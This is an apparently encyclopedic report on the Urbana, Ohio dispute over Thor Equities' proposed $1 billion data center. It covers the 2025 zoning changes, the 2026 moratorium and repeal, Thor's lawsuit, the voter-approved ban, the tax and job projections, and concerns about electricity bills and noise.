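# The Urbana, Ohio data center moratorium and Thor Equities' $1 billion proposal

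## Urbana, the proposed data center and the companies behind it

The Urbana data center dispute is a land-use conflict between the city of Urbana, Ohio, and Thor Equities, a New York real estate firm that wants to build a $1 billion data center on the city's south side. A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run online services, including AI. In April 2025 the city council changed the zoning code to allow a data center on the site. In March 2026 the council imposed a 12-month moratorium on new data centers, and in June it reversed the zoning change. Thor sued. In November 2026 the city's voters approved a ban on data centers. In *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers*, Martinez-Smiley (2026) interpreted this result and those in Piqua and Wilmington as a backlash against the industry.

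Urbana, a city of roughly 11,000 people, is the seat of Champaign County in western Ohio, about 40 miles northwest of Columbus. (Urbana, Illinois, is also the seat of a Champaign County, which adopted its own data center moratorium in April 2026, so the two disputes are easy to confuse.) Bill Bean, who first became mayor in 2011, says economic growth has been a priority throughout his time in office, and he cites redeveloped vacant land and new businesses as results. The city's projected 2026 budget is about $8.8 million, according to figures Thor gave in *Thor Equities highlights economic impact of proposed Urbana data center*, an article from the local news outlet Peak of Ohio. The proposed data center would cost more than a hundred times that amount.

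### The site and the building

The land is at the intersection of State Route 55 and U.S. Route 68, next to a factory of Rittal, a German company that makes cabinets to protect wiring and electronic equipment. It was partly farmland and partly county property before the developers came. Local accounts differ on which corner it occupies. In February 2026 Peak of Ohio placed the building at the northwest corner, but in June it described the whole tract as south of Route 55 and west of Route 68.

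Thor calls its project the Urbana Technology Hub. The council heard the details on February 17, 2026, at the meeting covered in Peak of Ohio's *Data center talk stirs controversy at Urbana City Council meeting*. The plan was for one single-story building, about 40 feet tall and roughly 460,000 square feet, that would look much like a warehouse from outside. It would be set back from Route 68 behind an earthen berm meant to hide it from the road. Construction traffic would enter from Route 55, and a loop road would join the two highways. The developers also described backup generators and closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same liquid to carry heat away from the servers.

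A building of that size covers about ten and a half acres, but Thor bought far more land than that in separate purchases. Residents began to talk about a data center after a local newspaper reported that Thor had bought a 47.6-acre parcel at the crossing, according to BeBeez's *Thor Equities looks to build 460,000 sq ft data center campus* (2026). The City of Urbana (2026), in a timeline it published to answer complaints about secrecy, dated this first purchase to August 2025 and put the price at just over $2 million. In November 2025 Thor bought a little more than 80 acres for just over $3 million. The city stressed that Thor bought all of this land from the property owners and none from the city.

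The two purchases add up to about 130 acres. By June 2026, Thor was describing a site of about 230 acres, according to Peak of Ohio's *Thor Equities files federal lawsuit against Urbana over data center project*. It is less clear where the other 100 or so acres came from. Some of it may be county land, since the county's agent signed an agreement in September 2024 to sell land there to Highland, a developer that worked on the site before Thor's name was attached to it.

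The first parcel alone could have held the announced building more than four times over, and the full tract about twenty times over. The city's overview document pointed to a single building, as BeBeez noted. But Thor's press release, printed in Peak of Ohio's *Thor Equities launch website to share data center project information*, described a "campus", which usually means several buildings. CyrusOne, which joined Thor in early 2026, wrote of spending $1 billion "across multiple phases" and of adding staff as it added buildings. Baxtel's directory entry *Thor Equities* lists the 460,000 square feet as a first phase. Thor later offered the city a settlement that would have capped the campus at 2 million square feet, more than four times the size of the building the council had heard about. The companies seem to have had expansion in mind from early on, even though the public argument in February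 and March was about one building.

### Thor Equities, Form8tion and CyrusOne

Thor Equities was founded in 1986 and built its business on shops, housing and industrial property in the United States, Europe and Latin America. It recently added data centers, which it handles through Form8tion, a London-based unit it set up in March 2023.

In at least two of Form8tion's other projects, in Van Wert County, Ohio, and LaGrange, Georgia, Thor found and bought the land, and a specialist came in afterwards or was expected to. In August 2025 Thor announced that it had bought 221 acres in Van Wert County, in the northwest of the state, for a data center site, according to IREI's *Thor Equities Group acquires 221-acre site for data center development in Ohio* (2025). BeBeez reports that QTS, a data center operator, has since presented its own development there. In LaGrange, Thor paid $50 million for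 270 acres and an existing warehouse, intending to build a data center with a joint venture partner, according to Bisnow's *Thor Equities Buys 270 Acres In Georgia For Future Data Center Campus*. Thor has also proposed a data center in Augusta Township, Michigan, where residents have resisted it.

CyrusOne, a Texas company that develops, owns and runs data centers, joined the Urbana project in the weeks before the March 3, 2026 council meeting, according to WVXU's *Urbana passes moratorium on new data centers, leaving $1B proposal in limbo*. At the meeting, Raj Vohra spoke for Thor, and Chris O'Grady spoke for CyrusOne and referred to its duties "as developers and operators". Thor's role was probably to supply the land and seek the permits, and CyrusOne's to build and run the data center. CyrusOne was already expanding in Ohio, having started work on a $150 million data center near Columbus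 in December 2025, according to New Albany Business' *CyrusOne Breaks Ground on New Albany Data Center* (2025).

It is unclear whether CyrusOne is still involved. Its project page, *Urbana Technology Hub, OH*, was still online in September 2026 and still described the company as developing the campus. But the page is weak evidence of an active project because parts of it are unfinished template, with Latin filler text in place of the construction schedule and a scholarship offer for residents of Bosque County, Texas. It could easily have stayed online after the plan was dropped. Peak of Ohio's *Urbana BZA denies appeal on proposed data center site plan* lists Thor, Urbana Investment Group and Highland as the parties to the appeal over the rejected site plan, but not CyrusOne. Local coverage of the federal lawsuit in June also identified Thor as the developer suing. None of this proves that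 CyrusOne has left, since it could be waiting for a partner to win the right to build before spending more.

### The unnamed user and the missing megawatts

Developers like Thor and CyrusOne usually build data centers for other companies, often a single large technology company that fills the building with its own machines. Neither firm has publicly named a user for the Urbana site. CyrusOne says on its project page that confidentiality agreements prevent it from disclosing customer information. The wording suggests that a customer existed, but a company could give the same stock answer about any of its sites.

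The companies' public descriptions also leave out the project's power capacity, the most electricity it can draw at once. This figure, measured in megawatts, is a better guide to a data center's effect on the grid than floor area. CyrusOne wrote that it had an agreement with the local utility, AES Ohio, and that the grid had spare transmission capacity at the site, but gave no figure for either. By contrast, Thor advertised up to 500 megawatts for Van Wert, and Baxtel lists Thor's project in Kingston, Georgia, at 150 megawatts.

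The Georgia project, the Kingston Technology Hub, has nearly the same name as the one in Urbana and the same $1 billion price. Price is at best a rough guide to power, so the Georgia project's 150 megawatts should not be used as an estimate for Urbana. Still, the ban that Urbana's voters approved applies to data centers above 7.5 megawatts, a twentieth of the Georgia figure, and it is hard to see how a $1 billion data center could have stayed under that limit.

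In February 2026, the developers gave the council cloud storage, social media platforms and emergency response systems as examples of what the data center's computers would do. Thor's later publicity mentioned cloud storage, video streaming and "other everyday applications", and CyrusOne added telehealth and email. None of these lists includes AI, but the user decides what runs on the machines, and because the user was unnamed, nobody outside the companies could check. The lists therefore don't establish whether the project would be an AI data center.

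### Who decides what in Urbana

Urbana's mayor is the city's chief executive and appoints its senior officials, including the law director, Mark Feinstein. The council must consent to the law director's appointment and removal. Under the city's charter, the law director is legal counsel to both the mayor's administration and the council, so both took their legal advice on the data center from the same office.

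The council has seven votes and makes the city's laws, including the zoning code, which divides the city into districts and lists what owners may build in each. The site lies in the M-1 district, which is for light manufacturing. If the code lists a kind of business as a *permitted use* in a district, an owner there does not have to ask whether it is allowed. The council made data centers a permitted use in M-1 in April 2025, around the time it annexed the land, that is, brought it inside the city limits. After that, the open question for a developer was how to build one there.

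A *site plan* is a set of detailed drawings and documents that shows where the building, roads, drains and so on will go. The developer needs approval of the plan before construction can start. In Urbana, the planning commission decides whether to approve it and also advises the council on changes to the zoning code. The commission's seven members are the mayor, the director of administration, someone from the parks board, and one resident from each of the city's four wards, whom the mayor picks.

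An applicant who disagrees with a zoning decision can appeal to the Building and Zoning Appeals Board, which local reports call by several names, often "BZA". Its five members are the president of the council and four ward residents, also chosen by the mayor, according to the City of Urbana's *Section 4.06. Boards and Commissions*. News accounts sometimes confuse the two bodies. According to the timeline in public radio station WYSO's *Urbana backed down from rules paving way for big data centers* (2026), Thor submitted its site plan to the appeals board, which rejected it in February 2026. Peak of Ohio's account fits the city's rules better. It reports that city officials judged the February application incomplete, Thor appealed, and the board unanimously sided with the city.

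A *moratorium* is a temporary legal pause on one kind of development. It does not change the zoning code, so a data center can remain a permitted use even though nobody may build one. Urbana's moratorium was to last 12 months, to give officials time to study the effects on utilities, property values and the environment. When a moratorium expires, the old rules apply again unless the council has changed them. In June 2026, the council repealed the permitted use, and that repeal has no end date.

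Voters can make the final decision on much of this. The table of contents of the City of Urbana's 1978 charter lists sections on initiative (voters propose a law), referendum (they confirm or strike down a law the council has passed), recall (they remove an official) and amendment of the charter itself. Even emergency ordinances are subject to referendum.

### Chronology

The dates up to 2025 come mainly from the City of Urbana and from Peak of Ohio's *County Commissioners address public concerns over proposed Urbana data center*, and the later ones from WYSO, Peak of Ohio and Baxtel.

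- **March 2024:** The county commissioners hear of a plan to buy land on South Route 68 for an industrial park.
- **September 2024:** The county's agent signs an agreement to sell land there to Highland.
- **December 17, 2024:** The council approves a pre-annexation agreement with a Highland company, 5-0.
- **April 22, 2025:** The council makes data centers a permitted use in the M-1 district, 7-0.
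- **August 2025:** A Thor affiliate buys the first parcel, of 47.6 acres.
- **November 4, 2025:** The council creates a Community Reinvestment Area, a zone where it can later grant property tax exemptions, 5-2.
- **November 2025:** The developer buys just over 80 more acres.
- **February 13, 2026:** Thor's engineers file a site plan, which the city finds incomplete.
- **February 17, 2026:** The council hears details of the project and takes a proposed moratorium off its agenda, 5-2.
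- **March 3, 2026:** The council passes a 12-month moratorium, 6-1.
- **April 2026:** The council sets up a study committee and begins to repeal the zoning change.
- **By June 2026:** The appeals board upholds the city's finding on the site plan.
- **June 16, 2026:** The council completes the repeal.
- **June 19, 2026:** Thor sues the city in federal court.
- **After June 19, 2026:** Thor offers a $50 million settlement.
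- **November 3, 2026:** Voters approve a ban on data centers larger than 7.5 megawatts.

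## How the city opened the site to data centers, 2024 to 2025

At the start of 2024, the farmland south of Route 55 lay outside the city, in Urbana Township, and Urbana's zoning code did not list data centers. By the end of April 2025, the city council had voted to annex about 220 acres, zone the site for manufacturing and allow data centers there. The city's summary of the minutes records no public objection to any of these votes. City officials treat the lack of objections as a sign that they acted openly, but their critics think nobody spoke because nobody understood what the council was voting on.

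### The county agrees to sell

At a meeting in March 2024, city officials introduced representatives of the developer Highland to the Champaign County commissioners, who run the county's government. Richard Ebert, director of the Champaign Economic Partnership (CEP), a local economic development organization, also attended. Highland was already working on Dugan Place, a housing development in the city. Its representatives said they also wanted land on South Route 68 for an industrial park and hoped to buy some of it from private owners and some from the county.

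The county commissioners described their decision in a February 2026 letter to city officials, which Peak of Ohio's *Champaign County Commissioners release statement on proposed data center* reproduces in full. They wrote that they had voted unanimously in June 2024 to let CEP act as the county's agent and give the developer a multi-year option to buy the land. They had expected an industrial park, which they thought would likely bring jobs and tax revenue and which fitted the county's comprehensive plan. They said that "at no time" had anyone told them the development might include a data center.

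CEP signed the purchase agreement that September. The Springfield News-Sun's *Urbana neighbors, Cedar Bog advocates push back against data center* gives the terms. The buyer, a Highland company called Urbana0624C, LLC, agreed to pay $35,000 an acre for 94.11 acres, or $3,293,850 in all. The sale would close only after the buyer gave the county 30 days' written notice. The agreement described the intended use as light industrial and commercial.

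That description supports the commissioners' claim that they did not know about a data center. It also suggests that they agreed to sell without finding out what the buyer would build. Erin Patton, who started a Facebook group against the project, made this criticism when residents met the commissioners in February 2026. She said that nobody pays $35,000 an acre for land to farm it, and that the county should not sell when it "did not know what was going there".

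Commissioner Tim Cassady told residents that he also wanted to end the agreement, but he warned them that it was legally binding. Its terms protected both the county and the buyer. CEP had signed a contract to sell the land, but the county still owned it, and in early March 2026 the buyer had not yet given notice that it intended to close. Some opponents thought the deal was further along. Judy Page, president of the Cedar Bog Association, wrote in *Urgent Request on Opposition to Data Center in Urbana, OH* that CEP "has sold" the land through "a series of quiet maneuvers".

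### Bringing the land into the city

The city could not apply its zoning code to township land, so the next step was to annex the land. That began with a pre-annexation agreement between the city and Urbana0624C. The council read the agreement on November 19 and December 3, 2024, and approved it 5-0 at the third reading on December 17.

According to the City of Urbana, council members had the agreement in their packets for all three meetings. It identified Highland as the developer and stated that Highland intended to buy and develop the land. The city does not claim that the agreement mentioned a data center. Peak of Ohio's report on the second reading, *Urbana City Council Passes Teamster CBA and 2025 Budget*, gave readers only the ordinance's title, which named the company but not the location or purpose.

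On December 17 the council also passed two supporting ordinances on first reading, one on the services the city would provide to the annexed land and one on zoning buffers around it. Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council Meets; Approves Several Ordinances* lists both as emergency measures. The city later wrote that the ordinances related to the annexation had passed after three readings and public hearings. These two are exceptions, but minor ones, because neither allowed a data center.

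The landowners who petitioned for annexation were Organ Farms, LLC, the county commissioners, the Madison-Champaign Educational Service Center and Urbana Health Facilities, LLC. Urbana Health Facilities appears to be the company behind Vancrest, a senior care home near the site, because the city's summary of the December 3 meeting lists Vancrest among the petitioners. Vancrest probably did not know what the annexation might lead to, and its assisted living director, Sharlon Conrad, later spoke in support of the moratorium.

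The county commissioners had agreed to sell county land to the developer and had joined the annexation petition as landowners. On January 14, 2025, they also acted on that petition as the county's governing board. The annexation then went back to the city council for a final decision.

### The April 2025 ordinances

The council took up the annexation together with a package of zoning changes. It read them for the first time on April 1, held a public hearing on April 15 and passed them on April 22. These are the ones that mattered most for the site:

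| Ordinance | Subject | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 4619-25 | Annexation | Brought about 220 acres into the city |
| 4620-25 | Definitions | Added "computing infrastructure providers" and related services, as well as car washes and dog washes |
| 4621-25 | Manufacturing district | Made the new computing category a permitted use, relaxed height limits on larger parcels and removed the land use intensity requirement |
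| 4623-25 | Supplemental rules | Allowed fences up to 8 feet high in front of buildings in the M-1 district |
| 4624-25 | Parking | Set a parking formula for data centers |
| 4625-25 | Zoning map | Assigned city zoning to nine parcels awaiting annexation |

The city added a category called "Computing Infrastructure Providers, Data Processing, Web Hosting, and Related Services", a phrase that federal statistical agencies use to classify businesses. It covers establishments "primarily engaged in" providing those services. The definition does not include the term "data center", but a data center fits it because a company that runs a building full of servers for other companies is providing computing infrastructure.

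Ordinance 4621-25 made the category a principal permitted use in the manufacturing district, which the definition alone had not done. The map ordinance then put the site in that district, WYSO reported. The council settled the zoning about a month before the land could enter the city, because the annexation was not due to take effect until May 23 at the earliest.

The city's published definition of a data center sets no limit on size or electricity use, so a small web-hosting firm and a $1 billion campus would count as the same use. The council could have required special approval for each data center, which would have let officials decide whether a particular proposal belonged on the site. Instead, it made data centers a permitted use, which left site plan review as the main check.

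Ordinance 4621-25 also made two changes that could help a developer planning a 40-foot building on a large parcel. According to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana Council hosts hearing and discusses changes to ordinances*, it gave larger parcels more flexibility on height and removed the land use intensity requirement, a kind of rule that usually limits how much building a lot can hold. The city left both changes out of the timeline it published in 2026. They also applied to factories, and there is no direct evidence that the city wrote them with a data center in mind.

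According to the city, no council member asked about the computing provisions at any of the three meetings, and no resident commented on them at the public hearing. All the ordinances in the table passed 7-0, according to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council meets for third time in April*. The same night, the council split 6-1 over the final plan for the 513 homes at Dugan Place, with Stephanie Truelove voting no. Members were evidently willing to oppose a development when they saw a reason to, but none seems to have found the computing ordinances controversial.

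### The land purchases

Thor began buying land after the zoning was in place. The City of Urbana wrote in its timeline that the developer bought the first parcel "in reliance on" the two computing ordinances. The city was defending the order of events, in which the council voted in public before any of these sales. But the wording also helped Thor, which argued in court four months later that it had relied on the city's decisions.

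The city's figures work out to about $42,000 an acre for the August 2025 purchase and a little over $37,000 an acre for the November one. The county had agreed to $35,000 an acre in 2024, before the annexation and the zoning change. The higher prices may partly reflect the value of the new zoning, though differences between the parcels could also explain them.

Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council reverses data center zoning change* reports that Thor bought nearly 100 acres from Organ Farms for about $3.4 million on June 5, 2026, less than two weeks before the council repealed the zoning change. This purchase accounts for most of the rest of the 230-acre site. Added to the roughly 133 acres that Peak of Ohio counts for 2025, it brings the total to about 230 acres without any of the county's land.

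However, the figures are hard to reconcile with the annexed tract, which was only 220 acres and also included property belonging to the county, Vancrest and the educational service center. Either Thor bought some land outside that tract, or one of the reports is wrong. The June purchase was also very close in size and price to the one in the county's contract, so the two sellers may have been confused in the report. It is unclear from the available accounts whether the county's sale ever closed.

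### Who knew about the data center?

On November 4, 2025, Councilman Thackery told the council that some people had raised concerns with him about a rumored data center. Mark Feinstein, the law director, reminded members that they had approved data centers through the April zoning ordinances. In the city's timeline, this is the first time anyone said so this plainly at a council meeting. By then, more than six months had passed since the vote, and Thor had bought its first parcel.

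In November 2025, before the vote on the Community Reinvestment Area, the zone for tax exemptions, Feinstein told members that the area had nothing to do with data centers. In February 2026, the city referred to the "Community Reinvestment Area for this project". Feinstein was right in the narrow sense that creating the area did not approve a project or grant an exemption, but residents who heard his assurance could fairly feel misled by the city's later description.

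WYSO reported that in this vote the council had approved an agreement negotiated with Thor. The city denied that there was an agreement, and Urbana City Schools (2026) reported that city staff had said negotiations had not started.

About 50 residents came to the council meeting on February 17, 2026, and many complained about a lack of transparency. Connie Flanly, who lives in a condominium development near the site, later told the Springfield News-Sun that her neighbors felt ignored and "betrayed". The schools superintendent, Charles Thiel, said the district first learned of the project from the local media. A petition, *no data centers in champaign county ohio*, warned officials against "rushed approvals or incomplete disclosure".

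Mayor Bean rejected the charge of secrecy. According to Peak of Ohio, he told the February meeting that the annexation and zoning had gone through public meetings and recorded votes, and that nobody had guaranteed a specific development when the city annexed the land. On February 26 the city published its timeline, with links to meeting packets and minutes. The city said it had signed no nondisclosure agreements, had made no "deals" and had no contract with the developer apart from the pre-annexation agreement.

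#### The city's case

The city's account of the formal procedure is mostly accurate. Peak of Ohio covered the April meetings at the time, and its reports confirm the three readings, the public hearing and the votes. The city is also right that it sold none of the land, but that doesn't answer residents' main complaint, which was that the city had opened the land to a data center without telling them.

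The city wrote in its timeline that it added the computing category because "a data center was mentioned as a possibility" in early conversations about the industrial park, and the zoning code had no definition to cover one. So at least some city officials had a data center in mind when they proposed the change. In the city's summary of the April meetings, the officials who presented the ordinances described them as an update to the definitions chapter and the list of permitted uses. The summary does not record any of them telling the council why the update was needed.

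This does not prove that officials hid a project. A possibility raised in conversation is far from a proposal, and Thor had not yet bought any land in April 2025. But Thor's account suggests that the plans were further along. Peak of Ohio reported that the company said in June 2026 that it had worked with city officials for more than a year, so the work would have begun in the spring of 2025 or earlier. Thor had a reason to stress this, because it was suing the city and wanted to show that it had relied on the city's cooperation.

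#### What a resident could have worked out

The documents were public, but to see that they opened the site to data centers, a resident would have had to read the full text of the definitions ordinance, realize that "computing infrastructure providers" included data centers, and connect that ordinance to two others that permitted the use and zoned the site. The ordinance titles did not make this clear. Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council approves projects; makes changes to ordinances*, which covered the first reading, listed the zoning changes only by chapter number. A year later, Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council takes action on data center zoning ordinances* plainly described the same change as making data centers a permitted use on light industrial land.

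In its report on the April 15 hearing, Peak of Ohio wrote that the parking ordinance included a formula "for the new use involving data centers". This is the best evidence for the city, though the city left it out of its timeline. The report's other descriptions read like summaries of what officials told the council, so somebody probably said the words "data centers" aloud a week before the final vote. This makes it harder to argue that the city kept the subject out of public view. Still, the phrase came near the end of a list of nine ordinances, after dog washes and fence heights, and nothing in it referred to the farmland on Route 68.

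I would not read much into the lack of public comment, since residents could have been either content or unaware.

The timeline also made the city's account harder to check. Its link to the approved minutes of April 1, 2025, when the council first read the computing ordinances, uses the address of the minutes for November 19, 2024. This looks like a clerical mistake, but it affected one of the meetings residents had most reason to look up.

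#### The commissioners' case

The city's timeline does not contradict the commissioners' statement that nobody told them about a data center. The city did not date the early conversations in which the idea came up or name the people who took part. If the conversations happened before March 2024, city officials introduced Highland to the commissioners without mentioning the idea. If they happened later, both accounts could be true.

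But the commissioners were better placed than most residents to find out. The county owned part of the land the city was annexing, and they had signed the petition. They could have asked Highland what it planned to build, or read the accompanying zoning changes. They also wrote in their letter that city council members had asked them about the possible data center. The commissioners did not name those members, so it is unclear whether any had voted for the ordinances in April 2025.

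Despite the city's timeline, residents were still telling the council in May 2026 that the information they had received was incomplete or unclear, according to Peak of Ohio's *Citizens urge “fixing the record,” Urbana City Council discuss data center zoning*. One of them, Brad Winner Sr., urged officials to "fix the record".

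## The promised taxes and jobs, and the worries about electricity and noise

Thor's argument for the data center was mostly financial. The company said the project would bring the city and its schools almost $6 million a year in taxes, and its partner CyrusOne said other customers' electric bills would not rise. But nobody had negotiated the tax agreement that would determine much of that revenue, and state regulators had not approved any special rules for data centers served by Urbana's utility.

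### The tax and job figures

In the week of the February 17, 2026 council meeting, the developers were projecting more than $3 million a year in new tax revenue, Peak of Ohio reported. Around the same time, school officials heard that someone had said at a meeting that the district would receive $2.8 million. By early May, Thor was citing a total of more than $5.8 million a year, with more than $3 million for the city and $2.8 million for Urbana City Schools.

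According to Peak of Ohio, Thor said the projections came from an internal analysis based on the expected investment, projected property values and current millage rates (a mill is one dollar of tax per $1,000 of taxable value). Thor did not say what property value it had assumed, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation. That number matters most because a data center's price includes a lot of computer equipment as well as the building.

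Thor pointed out that $3 million was nearly 34% of the city's projected $8.8 million budget. If the money were added to that budget, a single site would fund about a quarter of the city's spending. This would pay for a lot of police and fire protection, but the city would face a large shortfall if the data center closed or lost much of its taxable value. The full amount might also take years to arrive, since CyrusOne planned to spend the $1 billion in phases.

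Thor projected more than 1,000 temporary construction jobs over several years and between 30 and 80 permanent ones. CyrusOne promised "hundreds" of construction jobs but gave no number for permanent staff. It also promised a local career fair and said local workers would get the first opportunity at jobs.

Even 80 permanent jobs would work out to $12.5 million of investment per job. By comparison, the Vancrest senior care home has about 100 staff, according to the Springfield News-Sun. Maureen Willis, who heads the state agency that represents residential utility customers, told Ohio legislators in May 2026 that the state should welcome data centers. But she argued that they create fewer lasting jobs than traditional industry and that officials should ask what remains once construction ends (Willis, 2026, *Testimony Regarding Ohio Consumer Impacts of Data Center Growth*).

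### The tax agreement that never existed

In November 2025, the council voted 5-2 to create a zone where the city could later grant property tax exemptions. Some accounts of the dispute say the council approved a Community Reinvestment Area (CRA) agreement, but there was no such agreement. A CRA agreement is a separate contract that grants an exemption to a particular project, usually for part of a new building's value and a set number of years. The vote therefore set no percentage, term, conditions or payments to schools.

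After the November vote, Peak of Ohio reported in *Urbana City makes way for another Community Reinvestment Area* that the ordinance approved no project or agreement. In February 2026, the City of Urbana said its only contract with the developer was the pre-annexation agreement, which is consistent with that vote. By that month, however, Peak of Ohio was listing a "Community Reinvestment Area agreement" among the council's approvals for the site.

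Before the council voted, law director Mark Feinstein contrasted the ordinance with events in nearby Sidney, which he said had involved an agreement. He said any agreement for Urbana would have to come back to the council, and would do so only if it brought the city some direct benefit. Councilwoman Amy Jumper asked whether the council could remove the ordinance's language about "megaprojects," and Feinstein replied that this would not prevent one from coming.

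Councilman Patrick Thackery said the council could turn down a megaproject when someone proposed it. This was only partly true of a data center, because the council had already made data centers a permitted use in April. It could refuse a tax agreement, but the developer would have lost only a tax break, not its permission to build.

It is also unclear whether Thor's revenue figures accounted for a tax exemption. When the school district asked the city about the $2.8 million, the city replied that it would notify the district "if and when" negotiations began on a possible CRA agreement. The reply suggests that city staff expected the schools' share to depend on such an agreement. The district's treasurer, Mandy Hildebrand, had told the council in October 2025 that the schools must agree to any exemption above a certain percentage.

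Trenton, another Ohio city with a disputed data center, agreed to take 75% off the property tax on each new building by the developer Prologis for 15 years, WYSO (2026) reported. If Urbana had granted the same terms, and Thor's $3 million was the city's property tax from the new buildings before any exemption, the city would collect $750,000 a year, or about 8.5% of its budget. It would give up $2.25 million a year, or nearly $34 million over the 15 years. The schools would give up another $2.1 million a year unless the agreement compensated them.

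If Thor had already subtracted an exemption, the city could still have received the full $3 million. The two readings differ so much that the council could not have judged the offer without knowing which was right.

### Governor DeWine's pause on state tax exemptions

Ohio offers data centers a separate exemption from state sales tax, and it can be valuable to a business that buys large amounts of computer equipment. In late May 2026, Governor Mike DeWine told the Ohio Tax Credit Authority to stop considering new requests for data center exemptions while a committee of legislators studied the industry. His office stressed that this was not a ban on data centers, according to WHIO-TV's *'We've been ignored;' Community gathers for another protest against data center plans*.

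The pause was a change of direction for DeWine. He had earlier vetoed the legislature's attempt to end the exemption, which costs the state $140 million a year, according to *Data Centers, Ohio's Electric Grid, and Your Power Bill* (Goodnight, 2026), a report from the advocacy group Innovation Ohio. Days after DeWine announced the pause, the authority still approved a $42.3 million exemption for the data center company Cologix, worth half its state sales tax over ten years. State Representative Sean Patrick Brennan criticized the award in *Rep. Brennan Voices Disappointment Over Additional $42.3M Data Center Tax Break* (Ohio House of Representatives, 2026).

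There is no evidence that anyone had applied for this exemption for the Urbana project, which the city's moratorium had stopped almost three months earlier. The pause on the exemption also did not affect local property tax, so it did not change what a CRA agreement could offer. It could still have made the data center more expensive to equip if Thor had won the right to build while the pause was in force.

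### How a data center can raise other people's bills

A household's electric bill covers the electricity, the long-distance transmission lines that carry it, and the local distribution system. A large new customer can affect all three.

The clearest case is new equipment. A data center may need substations and transmission lines that nobody would otherwise build, and utilities have historically spread transmission costs over all their customers, according to the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Quick Facts* (2026). The office, which Willis directs, cites a study that estimated transmission upgrades cost U.S. consumers about $4 billion in 2024. A utility may also build for a data center that then uses less power than expected, or never opens, leaving other customers to pay for the idle equipment.

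But a large customer can also lower bills, and CyrusOne cited research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to support this. For example, suppose a grid costs $100 million a year to run and serves 1,000 megawatts of demand, so the cost is $100,000 per megawatt. If a 100-megawatt data center joins and the grid needs nothing new, the cost per megawatt falls to about $91,000. If serving the data center adds $20 million a year and all customers share that cost, it rises to about $109,000. The effect on bills therefore depends largely on how much spare capacity the grid has and who pays for any additions.

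The price of electricity is harder to control. Ohio's utilities belong to a regional market run by PJM, which covers all or part of more than a dozen states. When demand in the region grows faster than supply, prices rise for everyone, including households far from any data center. Supply prices rose by 10% to 35% for many Ohio customers in June 2025. The Consumers' Counsel lists this increase alongside the growth of data centers but does not say how much of it they caused.

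Goodnight estimated that data centers would cost the average Ohio family $70 more a month by 2028. The day after that report came out, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association blamed utilities instead, saying in *Utility Greed, Not Data Centers, Is Driving Higher Bills* (2026) that they inflate their demand forecasts to justify more spending. Even if the manufacturers are right, data center proposals can still raise other customers' bills. Kowalski (2026), in *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills*, reported that many of the nearly 150 data centers planned in Ohio may never get built, but that their projected demand will raise bills anyway.

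### Would AES Ohio's customers have been protected?

At the council meeting on March 3, 2026, Chris O'Grady of CyrusOne said the data center would not raise bills for customers of AES Ohio, the local utility, WVXU reported. Thor had made a softer promise in February, listing "protecting stable electric rates for households" among its priorities, according to Peak of Ohio's *Thor Equities releases statement about Urbana Technology Park proposal*. CyrusOne repeated O'Grady's assurance on its project page, citing spare transmission capacity at the site, and promised to pay for all transmission upgrades and other infrastructure the data center needed.

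The promise to pay for upgrades is believable for those near the site, because utilities can fairly easily trace a new substation or line to one data center. Deciding who should pay for regional upgrades is harder because they serve many customers, often in several states. Paullin (2026) drew this distinction in *Are data centers really paying their share?*, an article about a deal between Google and AES Indiana, a sister company of AES Ohio.

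The promise that bills would not rise at all is too strong. Even if CyrusOne paid for every wire and all the electricity it used, it could still add to demand in the regional market, where it does not control the price. One data center's effect on that market would probably be small, but not zero. The research CyrusOne cited describes what tends to happen, so it does not support a guarantee. Residents could not estimate the effect themselves because the companies had not published the project's power capacity.

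Ohio has rules meant to protect other customers, but the strongest ones apply to AEP Ohio, a different utility with a similar name. In 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) approved a tariff, or set of rates and conditions, for AEP Ohio's large new data centers. For up to 12 years, these data centers must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, even if they use less. A data center that reserved 100 megawatts and used only 40 would still pay for 85. Commissioner Dennis Deters stressed after the vote that the order covered only AEP Ohio's territory, according to Utility Dive.

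In August 2026 the commission also announced an order to protect AEP Ohio's other customers from data centers' effects on energy prices (PUCO, 2026). A data center that wants to return to the utility's default supply must give 180 days' notice, and AEP Ohio will buy electricity for it through separate auctions, according to The VW Independent's *PUCO issues customer protection order* (2026). This order does not cover Urbana's utility either.

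AES Ohio's equivalent was still a proposal. On July 21, 2026, the utility filed a settlement of its three-year rate case that included a new data center tariff, and said it expected the commission to decide by the end of the year. AES Ohio (2026) said the tariff would ensure that data centers pay their own costs, but its announcement gave no minimum payment or contract length. The environmental groups that signed the settlement were more cautious, and Environmental Law & Policy Center's *ELPC & Ohio Environmental Council Join AES Ohio Rate Case Settlement* called the tariff "a very important first step". In early December, AES Ohio still described the plan as under review.

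So no data center tariff backed O'Grady's assurance in March. Residents would have relied on CyrusOne's agreement with AES Ohio, and the company did not say what that agreement required if the data center used less power than planned or closed early. Willis asked legislators for statewide rules on these points, including minimum bills, financial guarantees and exit fees. She also wanted large data centers to show a credible plan for where their electricity would come from.

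Residents would also have struggled to tell from their bills whether CyrusOne had kept its word, because AES Ohio's rates were going up anyway. The utility first asked for increases that would have added $6.54 a month to bills in 2027, and more in each of the next two years, according to the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *AES Ohio Wants to Raise Electric Bills Again!*. The settlement reduced the 2027 increase to about $2.43 a month for a typical household. Neither figure is an estimate of what the Urbana data center would have cost customers.

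### Noise, generators and light

Much of the opposition came from people who lived or worked close to the site. The city's elementary and junior high school is across the street, and the Vancrest home and the Olde Towne Condominiums are just down the road. Sharlon Conrad of Vancrest said the state health department closely regulated the inside of the building, "but what about the outside of the building?" She said the home had 126 residents, 16 of them medically fragile.

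Data centers run day and night, and their cooling equipment makes a steady noise. Neighbors of data centers elsewhere have complained of constant humming and pollution from diesel generators, according to WYSU's *Backdoor deal or business as usual?* (2026), a report on the Trenton project. The Urbana petition raised low-frequency noise in particular.

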